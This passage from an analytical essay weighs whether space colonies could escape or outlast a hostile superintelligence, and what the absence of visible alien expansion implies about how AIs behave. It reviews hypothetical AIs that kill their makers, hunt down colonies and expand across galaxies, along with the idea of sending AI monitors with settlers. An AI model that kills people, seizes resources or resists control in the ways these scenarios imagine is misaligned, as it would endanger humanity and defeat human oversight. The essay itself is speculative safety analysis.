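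Colonies could instead try to hide. Aviel Parrack, commenting on Stone's first essay, imagines a civilisation spread over so many secret sites between the stars, each with its own fusion power, that nobody would bother to search for them all. Hanson, in a blog post that Stone quotes, is less optimistic about hiding near home, because he thinks a careful predator could map and track even the hundred billion or so comets around the Sun. Interstellar space is far larger, and an indifferent AI would have little reason to search it, but a malevolent one could search for as long as it liked.

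### A defending AI of the colony's own

A colony would need an AI to watch thousands of objects and respond within minutes, and Rendall relies on some colonies having a superintelligence to protect them. Stone argues that the defending superintelligence would lose. He writes that weapons have always been more powerful than defences, since any country could be destroyed within an hour but took centuries or more to build. A hostile AI that didn't care about its own survival could also use weapons that a defender never would, such as vacuum collapse. Stone estimates an 80% chance that a superintelligence could end a galaxy-wide civilisation if it tried.

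Several readers disagreed. Rendall, who had seen an earlier version of the argument in the comments on his own post, replied that most international relations scholars who find the idea of an offence-defence balance useful think it favours defence. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny, distant spot, and that the defender can avoid being hit by moving unpredictably. He put the chance that space warfare favours the attacker below 50%. Sharmake thought that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm would be practically invulnerable unless present physics is badly wrong. In the sequel, Stone largely accepts the readers' view and now expects basic physics to favour defence.

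These opinions concern mature opponents that both have superintelligences and Dyson swarms. In that case defence probably wins, except against weapons like vacuum collapse, which may be impossible. A colony centuries behind the AI would not have this defensive advantage. How far behind it is depends mostly on the colony's head start and growth rate.

The colonists would also be taking the same gamble that killed everyone on Earth, because their defending AI would kill them if it turned out to be misaligned. If a colony has a 20% chance of dying in an attack without a superintelligence and a 5% chance with a loyal one, it should build one only if the chance that its AI is misaligned is below about 16%. And an AI that stayed in its home system might have ignored a small farming settlement, but it would have good reason to attack one that was working on superintelligence.

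### Whether more settlements bring more danger

Rendall's case depends on there being many settlements, but Stone argues in the first essay that more settlements add to the danger, because each independent one might build a weapon able to destroy a whole galactic civilisation.

Ord agreed in part, in a comment on the essay, and offered a simple model. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone everywhere. If any planet survives, its people can resettle the others. Sandberg has recommended backup civilisations of this kind in an interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produces Wiblin's podcast. With *n* planets, the chance of extinction per century is roughly

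0.1ⁿ + *n*/1,000,000

as long as *n* is much less than a million. It is lowest at about six planets and then rises.

In Ord's model, a galaxy-wide attack always kills everyone, an assumption that Rendall disputes. In the last column of the table, each settlement instead has an independent 1% chance of surviving such an attack.

| Number of planets | Extinction risk per century in Ord's model | Risk if each settlement has a 1% chance of surviving an attack |
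|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 7 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 100 | 100 in a million | 37 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 23 million |
| 1 million | 63% | Practically zero |

With even a 1% chance of survival, the danger rises for a while and then falls, because the number of likely survivors grows faster than the number of attacks. This numerical version of Rendall's argument fails if the settlements share a weakness. Colonies would have no chance of surviving vacuum collapse, but they might have a 1% chance against a hostile AI if their distance, defences and habits differed enough that the same plan would not work on all of them. Resettlement would also have to wait until the AI had left or lost interest.

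Michael St Jules also objected that Stone treats the risks as more independent than they are. Nobody knows whether a weapon that can destroy a galactic civilisation is physically possible. If there is a 30% chance that it is, the total risk from it can't be more than 30%, however many settlements there are and however long they last. In the sequel, Stone puts the probability that such threats are real and could end a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day".

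Other readers thought people would prevent the problem. Buck suggested sending AI monitors with settlers to stop them from building forbidden weapons, and Finnveden expected very capable AIs to have plenty of time to find a solution before anyone settled the stars. Stone's sequel considers expansion by machines that only gather resources, and an enforcer with more resources than any settlement, which he admits is in deep tension with free will. He also thinks the danger would be much smaller if advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, since few would then risk destroying everything. Parrack sees a reason to want some common government even if defence beats attack, because nobody could stop an unconquerable settlement from torturing its own people.

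Most of these remedies assume that people solve the problem of controlling AI before they spread out. If refuges are built in case people fail to solve it, the settlers would have no trustworthy monitor to take with them. But Ord's model gives little reason to avoid building the first few refuges. With his figures, the risk keeps falling as humanity goes from its current one self-sufficient world to about six.

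## What the absence of visible alien expansion shows

If hostile AIs usually spread through space, one built long ago by an alien civilisation might already have reached the solar system, or telescopes might show galaxies it had rebuilt. Nobody has found evidence of either. The Fermi paradox is the contrast between the many places where intelligent life could have arisen and the lack of any trace of it beyond Earth.

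The Fermi paradox is sharp because the galaxy is much older than the time needed to cross it. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) describes a program that plans how self-copying probes could settle a galaxy like the Milky Way. The route to the last star was less than 1% longer than a straight line, so hopping from star to star adds very little distance. Probes travelling at 0.1*c* from near the centre, with only short stops, would need about 500,000 years to settle the galaxy, and could have done so more than a hundred times since the dinosaurs died out.

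An AI that began to expand somewhere in the Milky Way as recently as a few million years ago should be here by now. The absence of any such AI is some evidence about how AIs behave, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many AIs there have been.

### Garrett's proposal that AI is the filter

Hanson uses the term "great filter" for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads among the stars. If the filter lies in humanity's past, perhaps because life hardly ever begins, then almost no civilisations get as far as ours, which would explain why we see no alien expansion. If it lies ahead, something stops civilisations at about humanity's stage. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI stops them.

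Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, thinks superintelligence could arrive within decades, while self-sufficient space colonies may take many decades or centuries. He expects other civilisations to follow the same order, so that each develops superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. Rival groups might give AI control of their weapons and accidentally start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might kill its makers with an engineered virus.

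He compares this with the results of radio searches by using the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which civilisations appear by the time each one lasts. On optimistic guesses about life and intelligence, the Milky Way produces one radio-using civilisation every hundred years. The number that exist at any moment is then

*N* = 0.01 × *L*,

where *L* is their average lifetime in years. If AI ends them after 100 to 200 years, there are only one or two at a time, and a radio search would probably miss them. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett suggests that the lifetime might be even shorter, under 100 years. He counts from about 1960, when people could first send and receive signals between stars, to his estimate of 2040 for superintelligence.

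This could explain the lack of radio signals, but it explains the lack of AIs only if they die out too or don't expand. A nuclear war that destroyed people and machines alike would leave nobody to expand. But a superintelligence that killed its makers with a virus would survive, and Garrett himself says that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. One commenter on *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, a post on the LessWrong forum, concluded from the absence of alien AIs that AI is a poor candidate for the great filter.

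Whatever prevents such expansion also has to work almost every time. If one new civilisation arose in the galaxy every century, there would be ten million in a billion years. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of leaving behind an AI that spread across the galaxy, we would expect about ten such AIs, and the chance of there being none would be about 1 in 22,000.

Much of this difficulty comes from the optimistic guesses. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller, and with those, humanity could easily be alone in the galaxy without any filter ahead of it. In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) ran the Drake equation many thousands of times with randomly chosen values. In the main version, the Milky Way had a 48% chance of being dominated by detectable artificial intelligence, a 16% chance of being dominated by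 detectable biological intelligence, and a 36% chance of having neither. When De Visscher made life much less likely to begin, the chance of neither rose to about 95%. The main version leaves out such low values because theories that need them are hard to test, not because there is evidence that life begins easily.

Garrett recommends settling other planets quickly, so that if an AI destroyed one world, survivors on the others could learn from what happened. But if the AI outlived its makers and could spread through the galaxy, it could reach the survivors too.

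### Why fast expanders are hard to see

An AI's expansion speed starts to matter when it comes from another galaxy, because the distances are so large. Observers here can see the AI only between the arrival of its light and the arrival of its probes. If it started a billion light-years away, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, that period lasts a billion years at 0.5*c* but only ten million at 0.99*c*. After the probes arrive, the AI holds our galaxy, and no species like humanity can evolve in an untouched part of it.

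Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, turns this into a simple factor. Pick any moment in the past. Light that left then could have reached us from anywhere inside a certain sphere. Probes that left then at a speed *v*, written as a fraction of *c*, could have reached us only from a smaller sphere with *v* times the radius and *v*³ times the volume. An expander that we can see, but that hasn't arrived, must have started between the two, in a fraction

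1 − *v*³

of the larger sphere. This fraction is about 0.88 at 0.5*c*, 0.27 at 0.9*c* and 0.03 at 0.99*c*. At the highest of these speeds, 97% of the expanders whose light could have reached us would already be here.

An expander fast enough to go unseen is also fast enough to have arrived, so we can't conclude that the sky looks empty because expanders are fast. Suppose that expanders start independently and at random, and that on average three have started near enough and early enough for their light to reach us.

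| Speed of expansion | Chance that none has arrived | Chance that none is visible, if none has arrived | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 99.7% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5*c* | 69% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.9*c* | 11% | 44% | 5% |
| 0.99*c* | 5% | 91% | 5% |

The last column is the same at every speed because we can be unvisited and see no expanders only if none has started in the larger sphere. High speed makes it likely that we would see none only if we assume that none has reached us.

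Humanity couldn't have evolved in a galaxy that an AI had already rebuilt, so every species at our stage will find its own galaxy unclaimed, even if most galaxies are taken. But if nearly all galaxies were taken, there would be very few such species, and perhaps that should count against the theory that AIs have taken them. How to weigh this is a problem in anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that observers exist at a particular time and place. Different answers lead to opposite conclusions about how fast an AI would expand.

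### Grabby aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume that no alien civilisation controls humanity's part of space. They model "grabby" civilisations, which all expand in every direction at the same speed, visibly change the space they control, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. An expanding AI would count as a grabby civilisation, whether or not its makers survived.

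Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared strangely early. Evolution may have had to get through several very unlikely steps to produce a technological species, and the chance of completing *n* such steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times as long, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues suggest that there is a deadline, because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no empty space where new species could arise.

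"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" assumes that humanity's date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. On that assumption, it estimates that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

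If so much of the universe is taken, slowly expanding civilisations should cover patches of the sky, most of them much bigger than the full moon. Nobody sees any, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. Even at half the speed of light, humanity's view may not be typical. In their worked example with six steps and a speed of 0.5*c*, at least three-quarters of grabby civilisations can already see another when they begin.

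This would be valuable evidence, because the engineering calculations leave speeds above 0.5*c* in doubt. But the estimate depends on humanity's date being typical and on its early arrival being a real puzzle. The puzzle is much smaller if planets around small, long-lived stars can't produce advanced life. Hanson and colleagues reply that six steps would still put humanity among roughly the first tenth of civilisations, though that isn't very surprising. The estimate also depends on expanders making obvious changes, because if the changes are subtle, the empty-looking sky puts no limit on speed. Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers look for long, faint arcs where claimed space meets unclaimed space.

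The model doesn't determine what a typical AI would do. An AI that stayed at home would count as "quiet", and the model allows any number of quiet civilisations for each grabby one, so almost every AI could stay home even in a universe with fast expanders. Hanson and colleagues calculate that there would probably have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one for even one other quiet civilisation to have existed in the Milky Way.

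### Two ways of reasoning from our own existence

Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion*, used a similar approach called the self-sampling assumption. It treats humanity as a random pick from a group of comparable civilisations, here all those that arise in unclaimed galaxies. Olson examined 81 scenarios, combining nine expansion speeds, three models of when life appears, and three guesses about how late humanity is compared with the rest of the group.

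Olson's 2020 paper uses the rival self-indication assumption, which favours a theory in proportion to how many observers it predicts with exactly our evidence. If one theory predicts twice as many civilisations like ours, at this date and in empty galaxies, it gets twice the weight. Olson starts by treating every power of ten for the rate at which expanders appear as equally likely. The assumption then raises the odds of high rates, because more civilisations like ours would mean more that go on to expand. It lowers the odds of very high rates, because they would leave hardly any galaxies empty.

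The chance that at least one expander is visible is 1 − *v*³, which is also the fraction of the larger sphere that lies outside the smaller one. The expected number of visible expanders is 1/*v*³ − 1.

| Speed of expansion | Chance of a visible expander (self-indication) | Expected number visible (self-indication) | Expected number visible (self-sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 99.9% | 999 | 35 to 2,600 |
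| 0.5*c* | 88% | 7 | 0.2 to 18 |
| 0.9*c* | 27% | 0.4 | 0.01 to 0.95 |

The ranges in the last column come mostly from the guesses about how late humanity is. On either assumption, an AI that expands at 0.9*c* will probably not be visible from here, even with perfect telescopes.

But the two assumptions lead to different conclusions about which speeds are likely. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, show that self-indication divides the initial odds of each speed by *v*³. Someone who initially considered 0.1*c* and 0.9*c* equally likely should become 99.9% sure of 0.1*c*. This is because slow expanders leave far more of the universe empty today, leaving room for many more civilisations like ours.

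The self-indication assumption also makes it less likely that a civilisation at humanity's stage will lead to any expansion. If *q* is the chance that it does, the assumption divides the initial odds of each value of *q* by *q*. Even odds between one half and one in a thousand would become about 500 to 1 in favour of one in a thousand. Olson and Ord point out that this applies separately to each independent obstacle that all civilisations face. For example, it would make a civilisation less likely to survive until someone builds a superintelligence, and the superintelligence less likely to choose to expand. This gives colonists some hope about distant AIs but is bad news about humanity's chances in general.

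Without self-indication, both shifts disappear. Olson calls the assumption the weakest link in his 2020 argument and is suspicious of how little the results depend on cosmology or on when life appears. He mentions a well-known thought experiment in which a philosopher who accepts self-indication keeps betting that the universe is full of life, even as experimental evidence against that view accumulates.

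Olson and Ord predict that if self-indication is right, Breakthrough Starshot will run into frustrating and unforeseen difficulties, because its target of 0.2*c* will turn out to be close to the highest practical speed. Starshot has since stalled, but mainly because of cost and manufacturing problems, so this supports their prediction only very weakly.

### Searches for engineered galaxies

A civilisation that surrounded its stars with Dyson swarms would absorb their light and give off the energy as heat, so astronomers can look for galaxies that are unusually bright in the infrared. When Olson wrote his 2018 paper, the largest such search was a 2015 survey by Roger Griffith and colleagues. It could detect waste heat from about 100,000 nearby galaxies and found no engineered ones.

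There still seems to be no visible sign of alien expansion. In 2026, Vallstrom saw no sign of a civilisation that uses the energy of a whole galaxy, and noted that searches for Dyson swarms closer to Earth hadn't found any either.

A hundred thousand galaxies is a small sample, since Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach about 40,000 times as many. In nearly all of Olson's scenarios, the nearest visible expander is at least 250 million light-years away, and in many it is billions, so a search of nearby galaxies should usually find none. Olson thinks the 2015 result probably rules out scenarios in which expansion is slow and humanity also arrived very late.

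Olson and Ord calculate what a better search could add. Let *f* be the fraction of visible expanders that a search would have noticed. If it finds none, then under self-indication the initial odds of each speed should be divided by

*v*³ + *f*(1 − *v*³).

With a perfect search (*f* = 1), this equals 1 at every speed, so the shift towards slow expansion vanishes and people should return to their initial beliefs about speed. Someone who initially gave even odds to 0.1*c* and 0.9*c* would still be 98.5% sure of the slower speed after finding nothing in a search able to detect 1% of expanders, 88% sure if it could detect 10%, and 63% sure if it could detect half. Olson and Ord don't estimate *f* for existing observations. Finding no expanders in a perfect search wouldn't change the odds of *q* either, so it couldn't show whether AIs tend to expand.

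All of these searches look for civilisations that use a lot of energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a civilisation with advanced AI and automated industry would probably send out at least quiet probes, archives or "seed systems", which such searches could easily miss. Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes, which leave the matter around them alone, would be just as hard to detect. Olson considers invisible expansion but doesn't find it compelling, because he assumes that expanders want resources and thinks Dyson swarms aren't especially difficult to build. That reasoning is reasonable for an AI that wants as much energy as possible, but it doesn't apply to one that spreads only to stop rivals.

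### The case that old AIs restrain themselves

Some writers think that old AIs are common but choose not to expand. In Scientific American, the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue that organic brains may be near the limits of their size and processing power, and they propose rethinking the Fermi paradox accordingly. According to the online essay *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, they suggest that intelligent machines might not obey the laws of evolution and so might have no urge to spread, much as Ćirković and Smart argue.

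Vallstrom, in the paper subtitled *On What Super-AIs Are Like*, uses evolution to reach the same conclusion. Sharing helps a group survive, and those who have plenty give up little by sharing because an extra unit is worth less to them. For example, a hunter with more meat than she can eat can easily feed a neighbour, who may feed her next month. Vallstrom argues that AIs which compete and reproduce would face the same pressure to cooperate. Rich and secure AIs would therefore have little to gain from taking over a galaxy, and a reason to leave it alone.

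The argument holds only if the benefit of additional resources shrinks very quickly. Vallstrom counts returns as diminishing only if they eventually grow more slowly than every root of the resources used, including the square root and the cube root. Logarithms meet this condition, and studies find that human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income. Backup copies have similarly diminishing returns, because each new one adds less to the chance that at least one succeeds.

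This account works well for goals that an AI can nearly satisfy, but it doesn't cover open-ended goals, for which a second star is worth as much as the first. The evidence about income concerns humans, whose wants are unusually easy to satisfy in this respect. An AI that had killed its makers is unlikely to be a product of strong pressure to cooperate, so hostile AIs could be exceptions even if Vallstrom is right about most old AIs.

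The explanation fails if there are even a few exceptions. Vallstrom accepts that a single society could settle the galaxy quickly, and so suggests that "all old societies and super-AIs behave similarly". If the galaxy had produced a thousand AIs, and each had an independent 1% chance of expanding, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. For even odds of an empty galaxy, each AI's chance of expanding would have to be below 0.07%. Olson makes the same point about groups within a civilisation. They must all agree to stay at home, because one decision to launch one spacecraft is enough to start expansion.

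Vallstrom answers that the AIs don't choose independently, because they all face the same pressures. That could be true, but Vallstrom infers it partly from the empty sky, after assuming that old societies or AIs probably exist. If none exist, the sky would look just as empty and would not be evidence of their character. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* rejects Popov's 2026 argument that rational AIs would see no point in expansion. It argues that what is rational depends on the goal, and that an AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge would have good reason to send something to other stars.

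*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* argues, against Rees and Livio, that an AI aggressive enough to destroy its creators would probably have some interest in expansion. A hostile AI could lack that interest, for instance if it wanted only to protect its own reward signal, but it is hard to believe that every hostile AI in the galaxy's history had a goal of this kind.

### Staying at home, rarity and speed

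The absence of visible alien expansion is evidence against the idea that AIs are common in the galaxy and usually expand where others can see them. We can't use it to distinguish between the two main alternatives, that AIs are rare and that they stay at home, because we would see no expansion in either case.

How far it should raise anyone's confidence that AIs stay home depends on how common they expect AIs to be. Let *h* be the initial chance that AIs nearly always stay at home, and suppose that otherwise they nearly always expand visibly. Let *k* be the chance that the Milky Way has produced many AIs old enough to have crossed it. If *h* and *k* are independent, then after seeing an empty galaxy the chance that AIs stay home becomes

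*h*/(*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *k*)).

Someone who starts with *h* at 50% should raise it to 91% if *k* is 90%, to 67% if *k* is 50%, and to only 53% if *k* is 10%. Nobody knows how easily life begins, so *k* could be almost anything, and people who find the empty sky reassuring about AI are relying mainly on their opinion about how common life is.

The absence of visible expanders in the Milky Way is almost no evidence about their speed, because even probes travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. Their absence in other galaxies is evidence about speed, but what it implies depends on the anthropic assumption. Hanson and colleagues infer that expanders are fast, while Olson and Ord, who use the self-indication assumption, favour slow ones until a thorough search has found nothing.

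We could learn much more from a discovery than from continued silence. If astronomers found a galaxy cluster that an AI was taking over, they could work out how fast the AI was spreading from the shape of the region it had changed. Ruins of a technological civilisation elsewhere in the Milky Way would suggest that such civilisations aren't rare, and that whatever they built had usually died out or stayed at home. But archaeologists would also need to find out whether the civilisation had built a superintelligence before it fell to use the ruins as evidence about AI.
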